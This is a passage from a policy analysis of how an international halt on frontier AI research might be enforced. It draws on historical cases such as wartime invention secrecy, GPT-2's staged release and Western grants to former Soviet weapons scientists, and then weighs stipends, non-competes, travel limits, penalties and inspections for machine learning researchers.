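Daniel Gross, in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), studied more than 11,000 American patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The orders were most common in advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and officials lifted nearly all of them together when the war ended. Gross compared these inventions with similar ones that had stayed public. Secrecy made the inventions harder to sell, and it reduced and delayed later inventions that built on them. It also seems to have kept the technology out of public view. In later work, Gross found that companies affected by the orders shifted their patenting towards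 other technologies, a shift that lasted until at least 1960.

Economists usually count these effects as harms, but under a halt they would be the aim. The shift in patenting is the most encouraging result for supporters of a halt, because it outlasted the secrecy by fifteen years. But the orders lasted only a few years and covered patent applications during a war, when most inventors had patriotic reasons to obey and the government was a major customer for what they made. Gross's comparison cannot show what inventors would do if they opposed the secrecy and expected it to last for the rest of their careers.

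*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines what happened when scientists lost access to foreign research. The First World War cut communication between the two sides, and Allied scientists then boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926. Because the war disrupted everyone's work, the study compares scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from abroad with those whose fields had relied on leading research from home.

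After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Productivity fell twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research by citations as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

That ratio suggests that withholding a few excellent papers could achieve much of the slowdown. Gundlach and colleagues similarly traced most of the measured gains in machine learning to a couple of ideas. However, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger identified the top 1% of papers by their citations, which come after publication. A reviewer would have to recognise such a paper before it was published, which the NSA failed to do with Rivest's proposal.

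The scientists also kept working after 1914, but knew less about what others had done. A halt that stopped publication but allowed research would probably slow progress in the same way, with each group repeating some of the others' work in private. The slowdown would be worth having, but inspectors would also learn less about how far the most advanced group had got.

### AI researchers try it themselves

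In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and watched for misuse. In August two young computer scientists from Brown University released their own model of the same size. They estimated that the computing had cost about $50,000. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

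Shevlane's thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews to study this episode and other attempts to control how AI researchers share their work. It reports some "minor successes" but slow progress and resistance from researchers. It also argues that staged release depends on coordination, because one group's delay achieves little once another group publishes. An undergraduate tried to reproduce GPT-2 before the Brown team did and, after talking to OpenAI, decided not to release the result, but the Brown team released theirs.

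OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights but openly described the general method, which was already familiar, so how long it took others to reproduce the model depended on the cost of training. Newer chips have since made that cost much lower. Based on Scher's estimate of GPT-2's training compute, the sixteen H100s allowed under the draft treaty could train the model in about 17 hours.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and research groups, later recommended ways to publish risky work. Researchers could release it in stages, on a fixed date, only to trusted colleagues, or when another group was about to publish the same thing. The Partnership also warned that a competitor might launch a similar system during the delay, or that a conference might reject a paper for withholding data. These measures were all voluntary, and most were meant only to delay release.

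The case for openness often comes from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker, who can send out a repair within days, before the finder publishes. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI, warn that this reasoning may not carry over to AI research. Publication favours defenders if they can act on the information and if a good defence exists and can reach everyone who needs it. It does little extra harm if attackers would have found the same thing anyway. But nobody can send out a repair for people's tendency to believe a convincing fake video.

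These criteria seem to weigh against publishing a training method that reduces the need for compute. The only real defence would be to lower the treaty's thresholds and collect or monitor more chips, which might take years, while a violator could use the method as soon as it was published. Publication would help defenders mainly if violators were likely to find the method themselves, since inspectors would then learn what to look for. The treaty body could get most of that benefit by receiving the method privately, provided it could keep it secret.

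### What separated restrictions that held from those that failed

| Restriction | How long it held | Did researchers consent? | Commercial demand | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy orders of 1978 | About 2 to 6 months | No | Growing | Two inventions |
| NSA review of papers | About a decade, by Inman's account | Partly | Low at first, then high | A small field |
| Encryption export limits | About 40 years | No | Low until the 1990s | Products |
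| Recombinant DNA moratorium | 7 months | Yes | Very low | Certain experiments |
| H5N1 redaction request | 3 months | Reluctantly | Very low | Details in two papers |
| Federal funding pause | 3 years | Many objected | Low | Experiments on three kinds of virus |
| Call not to build mirror life | 2 years so far | Largely | None yet | One kind of organism |
| GPT-2 staged release | 6 months until a rival version | Only at OpenAI | Low | One model |

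Restrictions are easier to follow when they cover only a few subjects. Pierce notes that a voluntary American press code with a short list of military subjects worked well in the Second World War, while an earlier code failed in the First World War because publications that had not joined it released the information. In the H5N1 case, the board asked researchers to withhold very little but still gave up within months. It had made its request after the results existed, and it could not offer a way to share them.

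Biologists obeyed a moratorium that nobody could enforce because they had consented to it. The agreements among researchers don't show whether consent would last through a long halt, though, because none of them had to survive decades of temptation. The export limits on encryption lasted longest, and they did not need cryptographers' consent because companies could not ship products abroad without a licence. They collapsed when demand from customers and competition from foreign companies made strong encryption worth far more than it had been in the 1950s.

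A halt would have to last about as long as the export limits did, while covering a larger field than any other restriction in the table. Its supporters could still reduce commercial demand for research. If every large training run needed permission, a company would earn less from a better training method, because it could not lawfully use the method to build a stronger model. But the method would still help it train small models cheaply, and better ways of running existing models would be as profitable as before. Companies would therefore keep paying for some of the research that Article VIII is meant to stop.

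## Did paying former weapons scientists stop their knowledge from spreading?

Governments could compete with those companies by paying researchers to do other work. The largest attempt to keep dangerous expertise from spreading in this way began after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Tens of thousands of people knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the new Russian state could barely pay them. State funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. In 1996 the director of Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, killed himself. His employees had not been paid for more than five months and were "close to starvation", according to a memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region.

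Western governments feared that former weapons scientists would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1991 that about 60,000 experts were at risk of doing so. American officials were still basing their targets on that number sixteen years later, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

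### The programmes and their dates

In late 1991 Congress authorised up to $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. Programmes for weapons scientists soon followed.

The largest program was the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. The United States, Japan, Russia and the European Communities signed its founding agreement on 27 November 1992, according to CORDIS's *Protocol on the establishment of an International Science and Technology Centre*. The Russian parliament had not ratified the agreement, so the centre had to wait for a protocol that let it start work provisionally. The protocol took effect on 2 March 1994 and the centre began operating that month, so it paid no scientists for more than two years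 after the Soviet collapse.

By the end of 2017, ISTC had paid $569 million in research grants to more than 76,000 people, according to its *Fact Sheets*. That is about $7,500 each, spread over 23 years. In one year for which it published both figures, 24,984 people received an average of about $1,760. These sums were worth much more in Russia than in the West, especially in the early 1990s, when the average Russian wage was around $26 a month.

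NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)* reports that 342 of the centre's 448 continuing projects were in Russia in 2010, the year President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree announcing that Russia would withdraw. The Moscow office closed in July 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan. A sister centre, founded by a separate agreement in 1993, remained in Kyiv after the move. In January 2026 a presidential memorandum in the Federal Register (2026) listed the Kyiv centre among the organisations that the United States would leave.

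In 1994 the US Energy Department set up Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which brought together American national laboratories, American companies and former Soviet institutes. By 2007 it had spent about $309 million on 929 projects, including those still in draft. The department's second programme, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, began in 1998 and tried to create jobs in the closed cities where Russia built its nuclear weapons. It ended in September 2006, after its US-Russian agreement expired. Two Pentagon programmes also paid to convert weapons facilities to civilian production. One closed in the mid-1990s, and Congress cut back the other.

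### From permanent jobs to temporary grants

These programmes could aim for redirection, which means moving experts permanently into other work, or engagement, which means paying them for temporary civilian projects while they stay in their old institutes. The political scientist Sharon Weiner writes in the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* that all the American programmes set out to create permanent jobs, but that the science centres and the Energy Department's main programme kept shifting towards engagement.

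Engaging weapons scientists in projects was easier than creating jobs for them. Few Russian companies could hire a bomb designer in the 1990s, and most weapons scientists had never worked in a market economy. Engagement also gave managers better numbers to show a sceptical Congress, because they could count everyone who took part in a project. They eventually reported engaging tens of thousands of people, but they never created more than a few thousand jobs, "if that". Neither the science centres nor the Energy Department's main programme kept accurate records of jobs or checked whether those jobs still existed a few years later.

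The programmes that kept trying to create jobs had other problems. The Pentagon followed its usual practice of choosing the lowest bidders as American business partners, so it often got companies with no experience of Russia or of converting weapons factories. Russian institutes had expected advanced technology, but many of the partners made simple consumer goods. One scientist compared this to asking Los Alamos designers to make baby diapers. Most of the institutes that wanted to convert had made conventional weapons anyway. The Nuclear Cities Initiative had little money and faced growing restrictions from Russia's security services. Its managers concentrated on a few important projects, but these failed.

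The drift also changed who received the money. The main concern had been older specialists, who had lost most of their income and status and had few skills that private employers wanted. Temporary research suited younger scientists better. Many of them had more marketable skills and expected to stay in the Russian weapons complex, so Weiner does not consider them much of a proliferation risk.

Poor coordination among the American programmes made Russian officials suspicious. The programmes had no joint list of experts to reach, except for some who had worked on biological weapons, and several programmes would ask separately to visit the same secret facility. Russian security officials concluded that the visitors were there to spy, and the shortage of new jobs seemed to confirm this.

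Weiner's criticism is fair if the goal was redirection. But according to the National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996), the Moscow centre never meant to convert every scientist to full-time civilian work. It wanted to make scientists less likely to need a foreign buyer. A committee visited thirteen institutes and found that grants covered about half of a researcher's time on average. Most of the scientists still worked for weapons institutes, where they could spend the other half on weapons. The committee did not mind, because part-time civilian work was consistent with the centre's aim.

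Paying the scientists was a reasonable plan for a temporary crisis, because the grants only had to last until the Russian state could pay them again. Russia's economy grew by about 6% a year from 1998 to 2006. By 2007, officials at 14 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO interviewed reported regular salaries and little danger that scientists would move to countries of concern. The grants also helped keep the institutes and their skills intact, which the United States could tolerate because Russia was going to remain a nuclear power. A halt on AI would need to break up research groups and let their skills lapse.

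### What the auditors found

GAO examined payment records for 97 of the Energy Department's projects, which had paid 6,453 people. Of these, 3,472, or 54%, had claimed no weapons experience on the forms they filled in to get paid. Whatever they wrote on those forms, the 972 participants born in 1970 or later could hardly have contributed to Soviet weapons, because they were at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed.

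The 54% figure may be too high. The Russian government would not release scientists' résumés, and some American laboratory officials believed that Russian law barred them from even asking about a person's background. On one project, officials argued that participants had been told not to discuss their weapons work, but GAO found that some had been free to declare it. The money was also better targeted than the number of participants without claimed weapons experience would imply. They received 40% of the $25.1 million paid, or about $2,900 each, compared with about $5,000 each for the others.

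Still, officials often did not know whom they were paying. The department approved 27 people for one $1 million project that eventually paid 152. An American laboratory official was confident that another project employed former biological weapons scientists, until the project's Russian leader told the auditors that neither he nor his institute had ever done such work. The department cancelled the project that month.

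The department also claimed that its projects had created 2,790 long-term private jobs. It relied on reports from companies and institutes, which it did not check.

| What the Energy Department or its partners reported | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| 2,790 long-term private jobs in all | 898 were part-time, so some of these people may still have worked at weapons institutes |
| 510 jobs from a project on thorium reactor fuel | A separate Energy Department contract had paid for over 400 of them, and at most 12 people still did related work |
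| 350 jobs from making radioisotopes | At most 160 people at the institute, mostly part-time |
| 250 jobs at two Russian institutes | At one of them, manufacturing had not begun and nobody had a new job |

Even if all 2,790 jobs had been real, the programme would have spent about $110,000 on each. A 1999 GAO review cited by Weiner found that less than 40% of project funds reached institutes in the former Soviet Union, while most went to American laboratories. Congress then limited the laboratories' share to 35%. Scientists at nine of the institutes that GAO later interviewed had waited between three months and a year to be paid, and a grant that arrives a year late is little help to someone who can't buy food and has an offer from abroad.

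Officials at ten institutes told GAO that the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, who might otherwise have emigrated to the West. Bellona (2008), an environmental group that follows Russia's nuclear industry, quoted the American congressman John Dingell's worry that the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists. Managers at the Livermore weapons laboratory defended paying scientists of any age, saying that weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next. But if older staff teach younger ones, a grant that attracts recruits to a weapons institute increases the number of people who have the knowledge.

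The Energy Department never decided when its programme should end. The State Department had developed tests for when an institute no longer needed help, such as whether it paid salaries regularly, yet the Energy Department was funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that had already passed those tests. GAO recommended a complete reassessment of the programme, which the Energy Department said it had already done.

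### Were paid scientists less willing to work for hostile states?

The audits measured who received money but not what effect it had. A PONARS Eurasia memo pointed out that there had been little systematic assessment of the threat and no evidence that the programmes were effective. Deborah Ball, an analyst at Livermore, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, tried to provide evidence with a survey in 2002 and 2003.

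A survey covered more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied and been refused, and 38% had never applied. Overall, 21% said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12% among scientists with a Western grant and 25% among those without one. Ball, one of the researchers, concluded that "the programs work".

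If half the sample had grants, shares of 12% and 25% should average between 18% and 19%, not 21%, so the percentages probably come from different sets of respondents. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two groups. But scientists who won Western grants were probably already better known abroad and more likely to speak English, and they may have had better prospects in the West. Any of these could make a job in North Korea less attractive. Scientists whose applications were refused would make a fairer comparison, but there were only about seventy of them, and the 25% figure combines them with those who never applied.

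It is also doubtful how far the survey applies to bomb designers. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes, so the scientists the West worried about most were not in the sample. The State Department paid for the survey through its science centre programme to evaluate that programme, and respondents may have known which answer would please Western funders. Considering a move is also much easier than making one. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) concludes that the programmes succeeded overall, but that policymakers have to address the risk posed by the remaining fifth.

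Older scientists were less willing to go abroad than younger ones, and scientists who had done weapons-related research were no more or less willing than others. This complicates the criticism that the programmes paid the wrong people, because young scientists without weapons experience may have been more open to a foreign offer, but they knew less about weapons. Reducing the danger would require considering both willingness and knowledge, and the Energy Department did not have reliable information about either.

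### What a year's salary did for other scientists

The best evidence on what grants can do comes from payments to scientists, most of whom had nothing to do with weapons. In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced a $100 million foundation to save basic research in the former Soviet Union. Its first programme gave more than 26,000 scientists $500 each in cash, about a year's salary at the time. To pay quickly, the foundation used a simple test of eligibility, which was at least three publications in leading journals since 1988. It paid the grants within four months of announcing them.

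That rule made it possible to estimate the grants' effect. A scientist with two qualifying papers was probably much like a colleague with three, except that only the colleague could get a grant. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, matched scientists to their publications and addresses and compared those just below the threshold with those just above it. The grant more than doubled the publications of scientists near the threshold. It also kept people from leaving science, especially outside Moscow, where other funding was scarcer. It seems to have prevented emigration only among scientists in Moscow.

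The foundation gave a further $1,000 to the strongest applicants to share with their research teams. This also increased publications, but it seems to have made emigration more likely. Ganguli argues that the money kept these scientists productive, which allowed them to get jobs abroad later. Grants meant to keep experts at home can therefore also help them find work elsewhere.

The published version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017), confirms the main results and describes the effects as long-lasting. It attributes them partly to the scarcity of other funding. Studies of grants in rich countries usually find negligible effects, because scientists who miss one grant can often get another.

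The study is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the survey, though it answers a different question. The emigrants mostly wanted to continue their careers in Western countries, and scientists near the threshold had published only two or three qualifying papers in five years. The study does show that a small sum, paid promptly, can change what experts do when they have almost nothing else. But the money kept them active in their own field, which is what supporters of a halt would least want to pay for.

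### The known leaks

Some knowledge escaped, or nearly did. Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who had helped build the Soviet biological weapons programme, was desperate for work in 1992. By his own account, he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow that March, and the following year to the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia. Neither replied. His case confirms that a senior weapons scientist might try to sell what he knew, but it suggests there were fewer buyers than Western governments feared.

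Vyacheslav Danilenko is a more serious case. He spent much of his career at Chelyabinsk-70, where he became an expert in using explosions to make tiny industrial diamonds. In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives, of a kind that could be used in a nuclear weapon. The expert had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, officially on diamonds. News reports identified him as Danilenko, who denied working on nuclear weapons.

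If the reports are right, this leak happened while the Moscow centre was already paying thousands of scientists. It would have been hard to recognise at the time because making diamonds with explosives is a real industry that uses some of the same skills as weapons work. Checking only that Danilenko had a civilian job would not have revealed it.

The Soviet Union had also taught foreigners openly. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its biological weapons programme, moved to the United States in 1992. He told Congress in 1998 that Soviet institutes had for years run courses in genetic engineering and molecular biology for scientists from countries including Cuba, Libya, Iran and Iraq. About forty foreigners attended each year. Alibek said some of them had since recruited their former classmates. No salary programme could have stopped those courses, because the Soviet state had organised them.

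Iran could also buy Russian nuclear expertise from the institutes, with the Russian government's approval. Russia was building a nuclear power station for Iran at Bushehr, and some institutes that received American grants worked on it. Arnaudo reported in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* that some members of Congress asked whether the United States was indirectly helping Iran's nuclear programme. Weiner calls it inaccurate to say that American money supported an Iranian weapons programme, because the project was a power reactor. But the arrangement gave Iranian engineers legal contact with Russian specialists, so an Iranian official who wanted advice did not necessarily have to persuade anyone to emigrate.

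### South Africa, Iraq and Libya

South Africa faced a smaller version of the same problem when apartheid ended. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, had run its secret chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast. The military let him go in 1993, and he then made several trips to Libya. The American and British governments feared he was selling what he knew and pressed South Africa to keep him under control. In 1995 President Nelson Mandela's government rehired him as a military doctor.

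Rehiring Basson was cheap, and he knew more than anyone else about the whole programme, but the job gave the government little control over him. In 1997 the police arrested him in a drugs case and found trunks of Project Coast documents that should no longer have existed. Rehiring an expert does not recover papers he has already taken home. Nobody can establish how much, if anything, he told the Libyans before 1995.

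After paying former Soviet weapons scientists, the United States did the same in other countries. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, officials worried about what Saddam Hussein's former weapons scientists would do. From 2004 the Energy Department approved 29 projects there to keep the scientists engaged, on subjects such as radon exposure and salt-tolerant wheat, and by May 2007 it had spent about $2.7 million. The projects were short because of the violence, and officials at the American laboratory that ran most of them admitted that few could lead to a commercial product.

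Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003. American officials thought about 200 of its scientists posed a risk. By May 2007 the Energy Department had spent about $934,000 on projects such as water purification, but 97% of this went to the department's own laboratories to manage and oversee the work, according to GAO. The $24,000 spent in Libya was about $120 per scientist. The small sum matters less than it seems, because the Libyan government had promised to keep paying its scientists and wanted help mainly with converting their facilities.

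A senior department official told the auditors that the programme had expanded to stay relevant. The staff of an office set up to pay weapons scientists have an interest in finding more scientists to pay.

### Why did so few scientists leave?

Few Soviet weapons scientists are known to have gone to work for hostile states, and supporters gave the grants much of the credit. Alessi and Lehman (1998) wrote in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* that the Moscow centre had kept thousands of weapons scientists at home doing peaceful research. Lehman later chaired the centre's board. Their claim assumes those scientists would otherwise have left, but many scientists who received no grant also stayed.

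The timing suggests that the grants were not the main reason so few scientists went to Iran or North Korea. Funding collapsed in 1992 and 1993, before the science centres had paid anyone. If poverty alone had been enough to make scientists leave, many should have gone in those two years. However, foreign governments may have needed time to recruit them, and the promise of grants may have persuaded some to wait. The funding crisis also lasted for most of the decade, and institute officials told GAO that American money had helped most in the late 1990s.

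Many scientists also had their own reasons not to go. In Ball and Gerber's survey, most felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their research and put Russia's interests above their own. A majority approved of limits on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. People tend to answer such questions in ways that make them look good, but these answers are consistent with what most of the scientists did.

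Scientists who did want to leave often had better choices than a hostile state. Many moved to the United States, Israel or Western Europe, and others took up different careers in Russia. The institute directors GAO interviewed worried about losing staff to the West, not to Iran. These choices solved much of the problem for Western governments, but an AI halt would need every destination to be safe.

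The Russian state also prevented some departures. Many nuclear scientists lived in closed cities that outsiders could not enter without permission, and Russian law allows the government to bar people who know state secrets from going abroad for several years. In late 1992 officials stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were about to fly to North Korea. The incident is evidence that controls mattered and that at least one hostile government was trying to hire. Neither the science centres nor any other American programme could have stopped these specialists, since they were already on their way.

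Demand is the hardest explanation to assess. A foreign weapons programme needs laboratories and materials before it can make much use of a visiting expert, and it risks discovery by hiring one. The Chinese government, to which Domaradskij offered his services, already had skilled scientists. Iran seems to have wanted a few people with particular skills, such as Danilenko, rather than large numbers of unemployed physicists. If that was typical, paying tens of thousands of people was a poor way to prevent recruitment, and it would have been better to identify the few hundred whose skills a foreign programme lacked. By 2007 the Energy Department believed that mass emigration was no longer a threat and that "targeted recruitment" was the remaining concern.

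The grants probably reduced the risk of weapons knowledge spreading somewhat, particularly among scientists who were poor, had useful knowledge and could not get work in the West. Patriotism, police controls and better jobs elsewhere may each have reduced it as much or more. The evidence cannot separate these effects from that of the grants, because they all influenced the same people at the same time and nobody followed a similar group of weapons scientists who were not offered grants.

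Even a large benefit would be hard to detect. Suppose that one in every thousand of the 60,000 experts would have gone to work for a hostile state without the grants, and that the grants halved this number. They would have prevented thirty departures, which might easily have justified their cost. But whether or not the grants were paid, a sample of 600 experts would contain, on average, fewer than one who left, and a survey at Russian institutes would miss anyone who had already gone. Counting departures also misses advice given on short visits or by letter. Intelligence agencies may know of more cases than they have made public, and some leaks have probably never been discovered.

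The science centres could have collected better evidence by recording which applicants narrowly missed a grant and finding out where they worked five or ten years later. This would have given them a comparison group like the one Soros's three-paper rule created by accident. But they would have needed cooperation from the Russian government, which would not even release the scientists' résumés.

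## How could machine learning researchers be redirected, retained and checked?

The programmes for Soviet weapons scientists tried to keep experts from taking a few dangerous jobs abroad. A halt would require tens of thousands of researchers, wherever they live, to give up their current work for most of their careers. Governments could offer them other jobs, pay them, license them, restrict their travel or threaten them with prison. They would probably have to combine several of these measures, because each works on different people.

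### Other jobs

The mildest option is to redirect researchers to other work. Article VIII leaves much AI work legal, and companies could keep running existing models for customers. Scher and colleagues expect that most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". If they are right, legal jobs would attract the majority without much pressure, but would appeal less to people who entered the field to build the most capable system they could.

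Permitted AI work risks keeping people in practice for prohibited work. Someone who trains medical models every day uses much of the skill that a secret project would need. Grants for civilian projects similarly kept Soviet weapons institutes intact.

Safety research has the same drawback more severely, since it needs skilled people who work closely with the most capable models. But it appeals to some researchers. The researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2025). Governments would also want some experts available when the halt ended, so safety research suits a limited number of people whom inspectors can watch closely.

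Jobs in other sciences would take researchers further from large training runs and give their skills more time to fade. But a senior machine learning researcher might have to start again as a junior biologist. Some might accept that for the freedom to do open-ended, long-term science. Google DeepMind once attracted academics with that kind of research, and some of its researchers told Fortune (2026) that work on Google's Gemini models was displacing it. Public institutes could offer it again.

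### Paid non-competes

A non-compete clause bars a departing employee from joining a rival for a set time. Google DeepMind reportedly holds some AI researchers to clauses of six to twelve months. Some senior staff spend a full year on paid "garden leave", according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). DeepMind is headquartered in Britain. TechSpot explains that British law allows such clauses if they are a reasonable way to protect an employer's legitimate interests. California, where many AI companies are based, bans them.

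Making a researcher wait a year before joining a competitor protects a company because the field moves quickly and the researcher's knowledge goes out of date. During a halt the field would hardly move, so the knowledge would stay useful and a year's wait would achieve much less. A thirty-year clause would be hard to defend as reasonable under present British law. Governments would also have to pay for it, because a company barred from training frontier models would have little reason to.

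Non-competes bind only people whose contracts include them, which leaves out students, hobbyists and most academics. Critics of DeepMind's non-competes warned that the clauses might push researchers abroad. A clause lasting decades would give people a much stronger reason to leave before it applied to them.

Short non-compete clauses could still be useful at the very start of a halt, before other support for researchers is ready. The Moscow science centre, for example, paid nobody for more than two years after the Soviet collapse. If a government extended existing non-competes for a year at public expense, researchers would have an income while it set up something better.

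### What lifetime stipends would cost

A stipend would pay researchers for as long as they stayed out of restricted research, whatever other work they did. The cost depends mostly on how many people qualify. The table uses three of the head counts that Scher and colleagues collected. The payment amounts are assumptions, not reported salaries.

| Group | People | Assumed yearly payment | Cost per year | Cost over thirty years |
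|---|---|---|---|---|
| People fit to lead a frontier project | 150 | $10 million | $1.5 billion | $45 billion |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 billion | $75 billion |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | $200,000 | $14 billion | $420 billion |

The groups overlap, so the rows should not be added together. The totals also assume constant numbers and no inflation.

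A coalition that included the United States and China could afford any of these. In the seminar talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) put Nvidia's market value at $4 trillion, about ten times the largest total. A halt would also destroy some of that value, and shareholders might demand compensation before researchers received any.

Companies already compete for the best researchers with much larger sums. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, with part of his team from the startup Character.ai. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years to launch a startup with three senior colleagues. Current and former DeepMind staff told Fortune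 that the reasons for the recent departures included cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

A stipend would not have to match such offers, because a halt would shut down most of the business that pays for them. No law-abiding company would spend billions on someone who was barred from training frontier models. But a government that broke the agreement could hire 200 researchers at $5 million a year each for $1 billion a year, which many states could afford. Stipends therefore protect researchers from need, as the Soros grants did in Russia, but they can't match what a state determined to recruit them could pay.

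Most of the stipend money would go to people who would have obeyed the law anyway. If new graduates qualified, stipends would also encourage students to learn the skills that the halt is meant to let lapse. A cut-off date would solve that, but people who entered the field later would get nothing. Some recipients would have plenty of free time, a good income and the right to own sixteen H100s, enough hardware to develop many new methods.

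On the other hand, officials can stop paying a stipend, which gives them a milder penalty than prison. The stipend also gives them a reason to speak to each recipient every year. The cheapest row of the table may be the best value, since it covers a few well-known people who are especially useful to a violator.

### Licences, travel limits and prison

Governments could require a licence for controlled research, much as they do for flying an aircraft or practising medicine. The threat of losing a licence would matter to people who want to stay in the field, but licensing would do nothing about those who leave it or work in secret. A foreign government that obtained the register of licensed experts could also use it to recruit them. If licences were scarce, officials would be choosing who could check whether the halt was still necessary.

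Travel limits are harsher, and China reportedly already uses them on AI researchers. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report.

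By September the limits had reportedly spread to relatives. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, relays another Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission even for short trips. The reported rule does not ban travel outright, and it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone whose own travel is restricted.

China also has new general rules on leaving the country, which took effect on 15 September. Officials may stop a citizen from going abroad if that person has broken technology trade rules in a way that may threaten industrial or technological security. People who engage in illegal activities abroad may have to stay in China for six months to three years after they return, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

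These measures are meant to help China catch up with the United States, so they keep skilled people working. A government enforcing a halt could use the same offices and lists to stop that work. But the travel limits may also drive people out. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, notes that specialists with global ambitions may now have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Negotiations over a halt would give researchers months or years of warning, and those who most wanted to continue would be the most likely to leave.

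Travel limits would matter most if a capable state stayed outside the agreement, because researchers would then have more to gain by moving abroad. The coalition could also use visas to recruit machine learning experts from countries that refused to sign. A 1992 American law similarly offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states with expertise in weapons or other high technology.

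Criminal penalties reach the most people, including those with no employer, licence or stipend to lose. Article IX would require each government to set penalties that fit the violation and are severe enough to deter others. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest governments might consider extending the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

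In the 2026 paper on verification, Scher guesses that criminalisation, with the stigma and loss of investment that follow, would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Scher calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced.

Over thirty years, it matters a great deal whether research continues at 10% of full effort or at 1%. Suppose that progress, measured in doublings of efficiency, is proportional to effort. A field that improves 3x a year at full effort would then gain about 27x in thirty years at 10% effort and 1.4x at 1%. A field that improves 10x a year would gain about 1,000x at 10% effort and 2x at 1%. The treaty's thresholds could accommodate a gain of about 100x in that time, so a 90% cut in effort would be enough at the older estimate of 3x a year but not at the newer estimate of 10x, while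 a 99% cut would be enough at either.

Proportionality is only a convenient assumption. The slowdown would be smaller if the researchers who carried on were unusually able or had a government behind them. They would also have far less compute, which would make the slowdown larger.

Heavy penalties can also lead people to hide discoveries. A hospital researcher who stumbled on a much more efficient training method would have to decide whether to tell the authorities. Article IX provides a secure way to report such accidental discoveries, but it does not promise those who report them protection from punishment. Without that promise, some researchers would keep quiet, and the treaty body would lose its best warning that more efficient methods existed.

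### What inspectors could do under Article IX

Each government would have a domestic agency stay in touch with people who worked near restricted research and tell them what was allowed. The same agency would punish violations and run the channel for reporting accidental discoveries.

Other governments would not simply trust that agency, so the treaty body's Research Controls division would develop international checks. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on neighbouring ones. An official from the researcher's own country might watch, to prevent misconduct. Interviewing 5,000 people once a year would mean about 20 interviews a working day, and interviewing 70,000 would mean about 280, which a large agency could manage.

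The division could also track where these people worked. If several experts in large training runs left their jobs in the same month and took no visible new ones, inspectors would have a reason to ask questions. But they would learn less from employment records when a job looked innocent, as Danilenko's work on diamonds in Iran did.

Finally, the United States and China could place auditors in selected organisations, such as former AI developers or projects whose lawful work closely resembles restricted research. Scher bases this idea on the American nuclear industry, where the government has kept full-time inspectors at every power plant since 1978. They walk around, talk to staff and read the daily logs. An auditor in an AI company would have a harder job, because a forbidden experiment can look much like a permitted one.

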